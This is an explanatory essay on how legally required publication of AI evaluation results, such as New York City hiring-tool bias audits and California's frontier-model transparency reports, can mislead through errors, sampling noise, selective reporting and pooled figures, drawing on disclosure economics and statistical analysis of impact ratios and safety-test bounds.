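# How mandated publication of AI evaluation results can mislead the public

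## What the laws require companies to publish, and how an accurate number can mislead

A disclosure rule is a legal duty to publish specified information. New York City has had one for hiring software since 2023, and California has had one for the most capable general AI models since January 2026. New York State and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's that take effect in 2027. All four require companies to publish results of tests on AI systems so that outsiders can judge the systems for themselves. Even when every figure is correct, the results can cause false reassurance, which means that readers believe a system is safe or fair when the published evidence does not support that belief.

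The bank Standard Chartered has one such posting on its website. It covers pymetrics, a hiring assessment made up of short games, which Harver sells to employers. The software ranks each candidate against a model for the role and, by default, recommends those who score above the midpoint. In the posting, *Understanding Your Assessment*, Harver reports that 54.0 percent of 119,242 women and 54.5 percent of 164,014 men passed in 2024. It puts the ratio of the two rates at 0.992 and calls its tools "fair and unbiased".

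In the July 2025 report that follows this cover sheet, the auditor, BABL AI, says it did not certify the model as "bias-free". Harver did not know the race of 317,513 of the 474,711 applicants, about two in three, so the race figures cover only the rest. Harver ran the tests itself, at the default cut-off, which employers can change. The figures also combine candidates whom Harver scored on different models, and do not show Standard Chartered's applicants separately. The ratios may all be right, but an applicant cannot tell from them whether this bank's use of the games is fair to her.

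### The arithmetic of an impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom a tool moves forward. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If a tool only scores applicants, the auditor can use the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample instead of the selection rate.

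The four-fifths rule, from US federal guidelines of 1978, treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group, whether or not it was intended. The women in the example have a ratio of exactly 0.8, and if one fewer had advanced, it would have been 0.78. The ratio also doesn't measure how many people advance (5 of 100 men and 4 of 100 women also give 0.8) or whether the tool picks good workers.

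The colored scale on Harver's cover sheet has a second line at 0.9 and labels ratios above it "No Evidence of Bias". The federal guideline that BABL AI quotes in the same document has only the line at 0.8. That guideline is a rule of thumb for spotting trouble, and a ratio above 0.8 does not prove fairness.

### What the public sees and what only the state sees

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and a summary of the results is public. A bias audit is an independent calculation of how the tool treats sex and race groups. The law took practical effect in July 2023, and *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes it as the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial products.

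The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) specified the required calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined. In some circumstances an employer may rely on other employers' data or on test data. Under the codified rule, the auditor may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but the summary must still give that group's size and rate. The summary must also state how many people fell into an unknown category.

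The law sets no pass mark. DCWP's *AEDT FAQ* explains that the law requires no specific action in response to the results, though the ordinary laws against discrimination still apply. Vendors nevertheless announce that their tools passed. Eightfold's *AI Interviewer, audited for bias* (2026) says of the company's interviewing software, "It passed". Such a pass means that the tool met the auditor's criteria. Under the criteria BABL AI printed for Harver in 2025, a ratio below 0.8 does not by itself mean failure, but the vendor has to justify it.

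The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) deals with a different danger, catastrophic risk. It applies to frontier developers, companies that train general AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer can meet these requirements with a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and their results.

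The act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons such as biological weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The definition does not cover a model that treats job applicants unfairly. For the risks it does cover, each large developer sets its own thresholds in a safety framework that it must publish and follow. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

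Developers report some information only to the state. They send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Both are exempt from the public records law. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents. In the documents they do publish, developers may black out trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.

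The act also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), so developers have published under it for almost a year.

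The final version of New York State's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, follows California's law nearly word for word. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the confidential material. The office may also consider requiring further publication by rule, which could matter more than anything in the current text. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026. The amendment replaced the act's main text and moved its start date to January 1, 2027, so articles from 2025 describe an outdated version.

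Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits. Its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill became the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The auditor may see the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor judges whether the developer complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. A developer can comply in full and still release a dangerous model, so readers could easily mistake a favorable report for evidence that a model is safe.

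The European Union's AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk systems. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a provider's full test documentation goes only to the authorities, while the instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy, go into a public database. These rules do not yet apply to hiring tools. An amending regulation, in force since July 27, 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to apply in August 2026. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation Has Been Published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for uses such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028, for AI inside regulated products.

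Most scores in news about AI models fall under none of these duties. They come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and developers publish them by choice. The state laws on frontier models cover a benchmark when a large developer uses it to assess catastrophic risk under its own framework. This could include a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons, but ordinarily not a mathematics test. Developers can use a system card to satisfy the law, so the same document may contain both compulsory and voluntary figures. The ban on misleading statements covers catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, so it usually would not apply to an inflated coding score.

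### Four ways to end up wrong

The simplest way a published number can mislead is by being false. The trading firm Jump Trading posts an audit of Eightfold's matching software, BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025). It lists a scoring rate of 0.624 for women and 0.599 for men, and an impact ratio of 0.932 for men. But the impact ratio is the men's rate divided by the women's, which is 0.960, so at least one of the three figures is wrong. The printed ratio makes the tool look slightly worse than the rates imply, which suggests the error was unintentional. BABL AI still gave a pass on the criterion that covers the accuracy of the calculations. Independent audits and penalties for false statements mainly target false numbers like these, whether they are errors or lies.

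A correct number can also be noisy, because another sample of the same size from the same tool would have given a different one. A confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with a measured result, given the sample size. For the 50 men and 40 women above, the usual 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from about 0.6 to about 1.1, so the tool could put women at a serious disadvantage or slightly favor them. Harver's comparison of women and men covers 283,256 people, so chance could move its ratio by less than 0.01. BABL AI's criteria require vendors to calculate this uncertainty, but its published tables for Harver and Eightfold omit the intervals, and readers have to work them out from the sample sizes.

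An accurate and precise number can still mislead if it was selected for its result. A developer that tries ten versions of a model and publishes only the best one's score has published a true score, but this is selective reporting, which means publishing some of the tests, samples or versions tried and withholding others because of their results. Data can also be selective without anyone intending it. In the Eightfold audit, about 53 million applications had no recorded gender, compared with 21 million that did. If applicants who leave the question blank fare differently from those who answer it, a ratio based only on those who answer is a poor guide to the whole group. The posting doesn't include the information needed to tell whether they do.

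An accurate number is hardest to recognize as misleading when it measures something other than what the reader wants to know. A pooled result, which is one figure calculated over many employers, jobs or tasks, can mislead in this way. Suppose one employer advances 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and another advances 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women. Pooled, each sex has 90 successes in 200 applications, so the impact ratio is 1.0. At each employer separately, the less favored sex has a ratio of 0.5. The pooled figure is correct for the two employers together but useless to a woman applying to the first. The results in a transparency report can mislead in the same way, because a reader who wants to know whether a model is safe learns instead how it performed against thresholds that its own developer chose.

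These faults overlap, and the Standard Chartered posting could be criticized for at least two of them. The law treats them differently. California bans misleading statements as well as false ones, so in principle the ban could apply to a result that a company chose in order to deceive. The good-faith exception would probably protect a developer that honestly published a figure that was noisy or that readers misunderstood.

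### The case for disclosure

Supporters of these laws point out that without them, companies decide for themselves what to reveal. The California legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. It concluded that reporting had to be "mandatory, standardized, and objective". The New York legislature adopted almost the same finding. When every company must report, those with poor results cannot stay silent, and outsiders have reports to compare.

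Supporters also argue that publication improves accountability and incentives. In its findings, the California legislature expects openness to advance accountability, competition and public trust, and to give policymakers the evidence they need to reward good safety practice. A company that must publish a figure every year also has a reason to improve it before the next one is due. Local Law 144 relies heavily on this pressure because it requires no remedy for a bad result.

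Disclosure also lets readers find defects in the published figures. The city requires a count of applicants whose race is unknown, so anyone can see that two-thirds of Harver's applicants are missing from the race figures. The Eightfold table shows the rates next to the ratio, so anyone can spot the error. Without the rule, an applicant might have had only the words "fair and unbiased".

Some supporters of Local Law 144 wanted more from the start. In DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, praised the law as a "landmark framework" for transparent and accountable hiring tools. Its first recommendation was that the city say what counts as an adequate audit, because the law defined the impact ratio but not the procedures that would show whether an auditor had done the work properly.

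## Economic theory: when disclosure informs and when the discloser can game it

The usual argument for a disclosure rule is that companies with poor results would otherwise keep quiet. In 1981 two economists showed that, under certain conditions, a company gains nothing by keeping quiet, so no law is needed. Several of those conditions don't hold for AI tests, which explains much of how an accurate result can mislead.

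### Why silence should give a firm away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. She may say nothing or be vague, but she may not lie. If she says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because with three apples she could have said "at least three" and charged more. If she says "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven she would have said seven. Since buyers assume the lowest number that fits her words, she does best to state the true number.

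Economists call this process unraveling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent students average 2.9, and anyone judging them will treat each as a 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by revealing their grades. Once they do, the average of those still silent falls to 2.45, so students above 2.45 reveal theirs too, and so on, until only a student with a 2.0 has no reason to.

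Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", treating anything missing as bad news, so the salesman reveals everything relevant to the purchase. By this logic, a vendor of hiring software with an impact ratio of 0.75 would publish it voluntarily so that nobody assumed it was 0.6.

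Grossman concluded that when disclosure costs nothing, governments have no reason to encourage it. He told readers to treat this conclusion with "extreme caution" because it fails once disclosure is costly.

### The conditions, and how AI tests fail them

Unraveling requires claims that readers can check, but a job applicant cannot rerun a bias audit, because the employer has the data and the vendor has the model. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection. All of them gave auditors some route to confidential information, whereas outsiders who examine AI products have struggled to get access. An auditor hired by the company gets access, but the company may then control what the public hears. For example, the paper says that the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a hiring-software vendor,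 produced "conflicted reporting".

For products whose quality is too costly to verify, Grossman suggested a warranty against a failure the buyer can observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers would then suspect any seller who offered less than full cover. Such a warranty would be hard to offer for hiring software, because a rejected applicant rarely learns whether the tool made an error or another candidate was better.

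Disclosure must also be free. Smith presents a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia in which disclosing has a fixed cost, such as the price of verification or the loss of a trade secret. A firm discloses only if its result exceeds what readers assume about silent firms by more than that cost. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and disclosing costs a firm the equivalent of 10 points, every firm scoring below 20 stays silent, and readers value them all at 10, their average.

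Grossman also assumes that all buyers want the same thing and pay more for better quality. But the buyers of hiring software are employers, who may care more about speed than about an impact ratio, while the applicants who do care can rarely choose which software screens them. A vendor has no reason to publish its results if its customers don't penalize it for withholding them. A disclosure rule can supply the pressure that this market lacks, which is a better argument for such rules than anything in the apple example.

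Finally, readers have to be suspicious enough, and they have to take in what they receive. Economists have tested the first condition in laboratory experiments. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few pieces of the salesman's data. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and a skeptical buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. People who read only the headline results of a long system card are in much the same position.

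Grossman thought that broad disclosure laws could make this worse. A company that fears lawsuits over omissions publishes an enormous amount, some of it irrelevant, and readers have to work to interpret it. The disclosures can become so noisy that they no longer reveal quality.

### When a silent firm may have nothing to report

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. In the model Smith sets out, investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news, and a manager with no news cannot prove it. Firms whose managers have no news are average, so managers with bad news can stay silent and pass as having none.

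Let p be the share of firms that have no result, μ the average quality of all firms, and F(T) the share of firms whose quality is below T. Firms that have a result disclose it only if it is above a threshold T, which satisfies

T = [p × μ + (1 − p) × F(T) × (average quality below T)] / [p + (1 − p) × F(T)].

The right-hand side is the average quality of firms that don't disclose. A firm exactly at the threshold gains nothing by disclosing, because readers already value it correctly.

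Suppose scores again spread evenly from 0 to 100, and half of all developers have never run the test. The threshold for publishing is then about 41. Of the silent developers, 71 percent have no result and would average 50 if tested, while the other 29 percent know they scored below 41 and average about 21. Readers correctly estimate the whole group's average at 41, so they treat a silent developer that scored 10 as if it had scored 41. If only one developer in ten lacked a result, the threshold would fall to 24.

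In a later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye found that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether a firm has information. A disclosure rule can also reduce withholding if outsiders know whom it covers. When a large developer releases a new frontier model in California, outsiders know that it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. New York City's law is weaker in this respect. It covers only employers that use certain automated tools, so a job seeker who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer doesn't use such a tool or is breaking the law.

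Real companies disclose more than these models imply. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, perhaps to build a reputation for candor or to avoid lawsuits.

### Publishing the best of ten tests

A company that must publish a result may still be able to choose which one. Milgrom's proof assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He left open the case in which the buyer cannot check how many pieces of data the salesman has. The public often cannot check how many evaluation results an AI developer has.

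For example, a developer might run ten independent tests of 100 questions each on a system whose true score is 50 percent, meaning that it would answer half of all such questions correctly. The number of correct answers varies from test to test with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer can expect a best score of 50 + 1.54 × 5 = 57.7. If it publishes only that result, rounded to 58 percent, it accurately reports one test but overstates the system's true score by 8 percentage points.

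A reader who knows that the developer ran ten tests and published the best result can subtract 7.7 points and be right on average, but a reader who thinks there was only one test has no reason to subtract anything. If she calculates a 95 percent confidence interval, it will mislead her more often than she expects. The usual interval lies entirely above the true score about one time in four when it is based on the best of ten results, compared with one time in 35 for a single test.

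The table shows, in percentage points, how the published score changes with the number of tests. The last column shows how much the score would vary if the developer published the average of all its tests instead.

| Tests run | Expected best score | Standard deviation of best score | Standard deviation of average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 52.8 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 55.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
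| 10 | 57.7 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 62.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 |

A published score of 58 could come from one test of a system whose true score is 58, the best of ten tests of a system whose true score is 50, or the best of a hundred tests of a system whose true score is about 45. Readers can't tell which from the score alone. They have the same problem when a company tries several private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and reveals only the best result.

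Suppose readers know that half of developers run one test and half run ten, but not which. They could subtract about 4 points from every score. The scores would then be right on average, but about 4 points too low for developers that ran one test and about 4 points too high for those that ran ten. This would give the honest developers a reason to run ten tests too.

### When selection helps the reader

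In the table, the best score varies less as the number of tests grows. The best of ten has a standard deviation of 2.9 points, against 5 for a single test, so a reader who knows there were ten tests gets a more precise estimate from the best score than from one picked at random. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) prove in *Strategic Sample Selection* that this holds generally when the noise in the results follows a bell curve.

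With other kinds of noise, selection can hurt the reader. The 2018 working version of *Strategic Sample Selection* gives the exact condition for results that equal a true value plus noise. It depends on the noise distribution's density divided by its cumulative probability. Selection helps the reader if the logarithm of that ratio is concave, and harms her if it is convex and the noise has no upper limit. Under a bell curve, very high results are rare, so the best result varies less than a typical one. Under an exponential distribution, very high results are more common, and the best result varies more than a typical one. The Gumbel distribution falls between these two, and under it selection raises the result by a fixed amount without changing its spread. The reader subtracts that amount and learns as much as she would have without selection, so the developer gains nothing by paying for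 the extra tests.

These comparisons are with a single random result. Publishing all ten results would be even better, since their average has a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. But Di Tillio and colleagues construct an example in which a reader is better off letting the developer choose which result to show. The developer would not pay for tests if it had to show every result, but it will if it can show only the better of two. The example is less relevant where the law already requires companies to test.

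A reader is usually worse off when she doesn't know how many tests were run, and always is when the noise follows a Gumbel distribution. When the noise is normally distributed, a reader who can't tell whether she is seeing the only result or the better of two still often makes better decisions than she would with a randomly chosen result.

A reader who doesn't know that the results are selected can also gain. If she is strongly inclined to reject a system and accepts only a very high score, selection pushes more good systems than bad ones over her threshold. If she starts out undecided and the noise is symmetric, seeing the better of two results adds exactly as much harm from wrong acceptances as it removes from wrong rejections. So hidden selection doesn't make every decision worse, even though it inflates the score each time.

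*Persuasion Bias in Science* tested this theory in a laboratory. The participants playing researchers selected results as predicted, but those judging the results did not behave as the theory predicts. The researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample, although in theory this ability should sometimes have hurt them.

### D-hacking: choosing the model that looks fairest

Vendors can select among models as well as tests. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) demonstrates this practice, analyzes how US discrimination law and proposed AI rules treat it, and recommends ways to prevent it. According to a 2022 project description from Columbia's Data Science Institute, the researchers planned to search a large family of models for ones that performed well overall but differed in fairness. They would then check the fairest-looking model on data not used in the search, where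 they expected it could do worse.

Suppose a vendor has ten equally accurate models, each of which would in the long run advance 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, an impact ratio of 0.75. The vendor tests each model on a different sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Each model has about a 15 percent chance of scoring 0.8 or more by luck, so there is about an 80 percent chance that at least one of the ten will. The best ratio will typically be about 0.82. The vendor can publish that ratio as evidence that the tool satisfies the four-fifths rule, but with new applicants it will tend to fall back to 0.75. In practice, vendors often test their models on the same applicants, which makes the models' sampling errors correlated and the inflation smaller.

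Searching for a fairer model is legitimate in itself. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that companies in areas such as housing, employment and credit should have a duty to do it. They write that almost any prediction problem has several models that perform equally well but can differ in how they affect demographic groups. A search can therefore find a model that really is fairer, or one that only appears fairer by chance on the data used. A bias audit based on people who applied after the vendor chose its model would largely remove this effect of chance, but an audit that reused the vendor's development data would reproduce it.

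### What happens when more depends on the number

Even a company that runs one test and publishes the result faithfully can prepare for that test. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can do more than that. As the stakes rise, the observed action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. The paper discusses credit scores, school tests and web searches as examples.

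A simplified numerical example shows why. Suppose that, without special preparation, developers' scores on a safety test would have a standard deviation of 5 points. When little depends on the test, preparation adds an amount that varies between developers with a standard deviation of 1 point and is unrelated to their unprepared scores. Differences in unprepared scores then account for 25 / (25 + 1), or 96 percent, of the variance in published scores. If higher stakes raise the standard deviation of the gains from preparation to 10 points, that share falls to 25 / (25 + 100), or 20 percent. Readers can subtract the average gain, but they cannot tell how much any one developer gained.

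Frankel and Kartik also show that adding observers, which is the purpose of disclosure rules, can leave the existing ones worse informed. An employer that used to ask a vendor privately for its test results may find them less useful once the vendor is also preparing them for regulators, journalists and investors. But if the easiest way to raise an impact ratio is to make the tool fairer, higher stakes lead vendors to do so, which is what supporters of disclosure want.

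### What a rational reader can be led to believe

A company can also gain by designing the test, even if it publishes every result and readers know exactly what it did. In an example from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants to convict as many defendants as possible, and a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the outcome truthfully.

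The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then exactly as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, knowing that half of those 60 are innocent. She gets 70 cases right, the same number as if she had skipped the investigation and acquitted everyone. A developer that picks its own tests and thresholds, as California's law allows, has some of the prosecutor's freedom.

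The judge gains nothing from the investigation, but it doesn't mislead her either. She correctly believes that half of the incriminated defendants are guilty and that all the defendants who weren't incriminated are innocent. Her average estimate of guilt across all 100 defendants is still 30 percent. Similarly, a company can keep readers ignorant, and they may be wrong about a particular system, but it cannot make them too optimistic on average if they know how it chooses its tests and results and reason correctly from that. It can do so only if readers ignore selection they know about or have no reason to suspect selection.

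## Statistical analysis: how much the published figures move by chance

If a company runs a single test on every applicant it has data for and publishes the result, whatever it is, readers have no selection to correct for. But the result would still have been different with other applicants or test questions, and in many audits that difference could turn a pass into a fail. More data reduces this variation, but the prescribed metric can still leave out the part of the score range that determines who gets hired.

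### The sampling error of an impact ratio

A tool that would select a share p of a group in the long run will select a slightly different share of any particular n applicants. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, work from the fact that this share has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. An impact ratio divides one such share by another, so it inherits the errors of both. The calculation is easier with the natural logarithm of the ratio, because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference, and the variances of two independent errors add. A standard approximation called the delta method then gives

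variance of ln(impact ratio) ≈ (1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂),

where p₁ and n₁ are the first group's true selection rate and number of applicants, and p₂ and n₂ are the second group's.

Even a fair tool that selects half of each sex in the long run can show a low ratio in an audit of 200 men and 40 women. The men contribute 0.5/(200 × 0.5) = 0.005 to the variance of the ratio's logarithm, and the women contribute 0.5/(40 × 0.5) = 0.025, so most of the noise comes from the smaller group. The standard deviation of the logarithm is √0.03, or 0.173. A ratio of 0.8 has a logarithm of −0.223, which is 1.29 standard deviations below zero, so the women's ratio falls below 0.8 about 10 percent of the time. The men's ratio does so about as often. Roughly one audit in five of this tool would therefore show a ratio below 0.8 for one sex.

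Suppose the tool instead selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, a true ratio of 0.7. The standard deviation rises to 0.227, and the observed ratio is above 0.8 about 28 percent of the time. This figure and the earlier one for the fair tool are approximations based on a bell curve. Summing the exact probabilities of the possible outcomes gives between 11 and 12 percent for the fair tool and about 27 percent for the unfair one.

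The table repeats the approximate calculation for other numbers of applicants, always with five men for every woman.

| Men | Women | Fair tool: women's ratio below 0.8 | True ratio 0.7: women's ratio above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 18% | 34% |
| 200 | 40 | 10% | 28% |
| 500 | 100 | 2% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.2% | 9% |
| 2,000 | 400 | under 0.01% | 3% |

With 1,000 men and 200 women, false alarms almost disappear, but about one audit in eleven would still miss the unfair tool, mainly because its 0.7 is closer to the threshold than the fair tool's 1.0.

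Low selection rates make the ratio noisier. *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a practice that selects 67 percent of Black applicants and 90 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.74. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.71 to 0.78, all of it below 0.8. If the practice selected 6.7 and 9 percent, the ratio would be the same, but the interval would run from 0.55 to 1.01.

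Comparing many small groups makes the impact ratio less reliable, because its denominator is the highest selection rate of any group, which is then partly luck. New York City's rules list seven race and ethnicity categories, which make 14 combinations with two sexes. If each combination had 100 applicants and the tool selected half of every group in the long run, the highest observed rate would typically be about 58 percent and the lowest about 42 percent. The group with the lowest rate would have an impact ratio of about 0.71 by chance alone. Holistic AI, a company that helps employers comply with the law, points out that the rules give no guidance on how many applicants are needed for a meaningful analysis.

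All these calculations assume that the applicants in the data resemble those the tool will judge next. That assumption may be wrong when many records don't include the applicant's race or sex.

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, used simulation to measure the effect of sample size. They trained models on public records, audited each one on a large set of people it had not been trained on, and then repeated the audit on smaller and smaller samples. One model predicted which of about 26,000 people on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years. With a true disparity of −0.07, a gap of 7 percentage points to the disadvantage of Black parolees, more than 10 percent of samples of 1,000 people and about 25 percent of samples of 500 made the model look slightly unfair to white parolees instead.

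Those error rates are higher than sampling error alone would produce. With the dataset's mix of Black and white parolees, the ordinary formula for sampling error predicts a reversal in about 1 percent of samples of 1,000 and 6 percent of samples of 500. The simulations added variation by randomly dividing the data into training and audit sets 100 times and resampling the audit data 500 times. The published rates therefore probably overstate the risk in a single audit of a fixed model. Zaccour and colleagues found that such reversals are very unlikely when a model is strongly biased. They consider audits of fewer than 1,000 people unreliable and advise auditors to compute many estimates from resampled data instead of relying on a single value.

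### The four-fifths rule in small samples

The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission put the four-fifths rule into its guidelines without running any simulations to test how it would behave. According to Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, the committee that first suggested the rule thought statistical tests might be too difficult for many of the people who would enforce employment rules.

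Roth and colleagues simulated a two-stage hiring process in which majority and minority applicants came from identical populations, so any difference between the groups was luck. With 200 applicants, 12 percent of them from the minority, the rule gave a false alarm 10 to 35 percent of the time when the employer selected 10 or 30 percent of applicants. For a single stage with 24 minority and 176 majority applicants, the formula above gives similar false alarm rates of about 25 percent when the employer selects 30 percent of applicants and 37 percent when it selects 10 percent.

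Adding a test of statistical significance removed many of the false alarms. Such a test calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the groups were equal. By convention, the gap is significant if this would happen less than 5 percent of the time. But with the test added, unfair tools also pass the audit more often. In the example with 200 men, 40 women and a true ratio of 0.7, the women's ratio falls below 0.8 in about 72 percent of audits, but the gap is statistically significant in only a little over 40 percent.

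By Singh and colleagues' formula, an auditor needs about 330 applicants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap between 50 and 35 percent if half the applicants are women, and about 580 if there are five men for every woman. Publishing surgeons' results raises the same problem when the surgeons perform few operations.

Federal practice also includes a check that needs no statistics. The analyst recalculates the ratio as if the employer had selected one more person from the disadvantaged group and one fewer from the other. If 100 of 200 men and 15 of 40 women advance, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75. Swapping one person raises it to 0.81, so a reader should not give much weight to the original figure.

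In a second set of simulations, Roth and colleagues used the differences between groups that earlier research had found in real selection tests. An employer that used a cognitive ability test and then a structured interview would violate the rule about 75 percent of the time, and most of those violations would not be due to chance. But a reader can't tell from a ratio below 0.8 alone whether it came from chance, a real difference in scores or an unfair process.

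### Scores above the median

The median cut-off that Local Law 144 allows for scoring tools measures fairness for an employer that advances the top half of its applicants. An employer that interviews the top tenth may get a very different result, however large the sample is.

*Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which both groups' scores average 50 but one group's are more spread out. Suppose the standard deviations are 8 and 12. Half of each group scores above 50, so the published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 60, it interviews about 11 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, a ratio of 0.52. If it only rejects people who score below 40, the second group is at a disadvantage instead, with a ratio of 0.89. In another of the paper's examples, the lower halves of the two groups score alike, but the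 upper halves cluster around 70 in the first group and 80 in the second. The published ratio is again close to 1.0, even though the best candidates from the first group lose out at any high cut-off.

They then examined real scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company, which had trained ten models and passed everyone who scored at least 50 out of 100. Considering sex and ethnicity separately for each model gave 20 comparisons. In 16 of them, the same groups had ratios below 0.8 at the median as at the company's cut-off. In three, a group's ratio was at least 0.8 at the median but below 0.8 at the company's cut-off. In one of these three, candidates of two or more races had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the company's cut-off. Another was a near tie, with ratios of 0.800 and 0.786. In the remaining comparison, the error went the other way, and Asian candidates had a ratio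 just under 0.8 at the median (0.80 when rounded) and 0.91 at the company's cut-off.

The real data show that the median can mislead in both directions, though it usually did not. They provide little evidence about top scorers because the company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, so the evidence on that point is still theoretical. Filippi and colleagues, who work at Holistic AI, propose two alternatives to the median: the average impact ratio over all possible cut-offs, and the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. They accept that if an employer uses a known cut-off, the auditor should test that one.

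A higher cut-off makes an audit less precise for the same number of applicants. The factor (1 − p)/p in the variance formula is 1 when the tool selects half the applicants and 9 when it selects a tenth, so an audit at the top tenth needs about nine times as many applicants as one at the median for the same precision. The median is statistically convenient for comparing two groups, even where few employers would set their cut-off there.

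### When a safety test finds no failures

Tests of catastrophic risk often look for something that should never happen, such as a model giving usable instructions for a biological weapon. A developer may report that it made 100 attempts and the model refused every time. If the true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 100 refusals in 100 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

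A rate of 3 percent would mean 30,000 failures in a million such requests, and someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one failure. To show that failures are rarer than one in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure.

The table compares this bound with the uncertainty of an ordinary score near 50 percent.

| Independent trials | 95% margin for a score near 50% | Upper bound on failure rate after no failures |
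|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | 14% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 3% |
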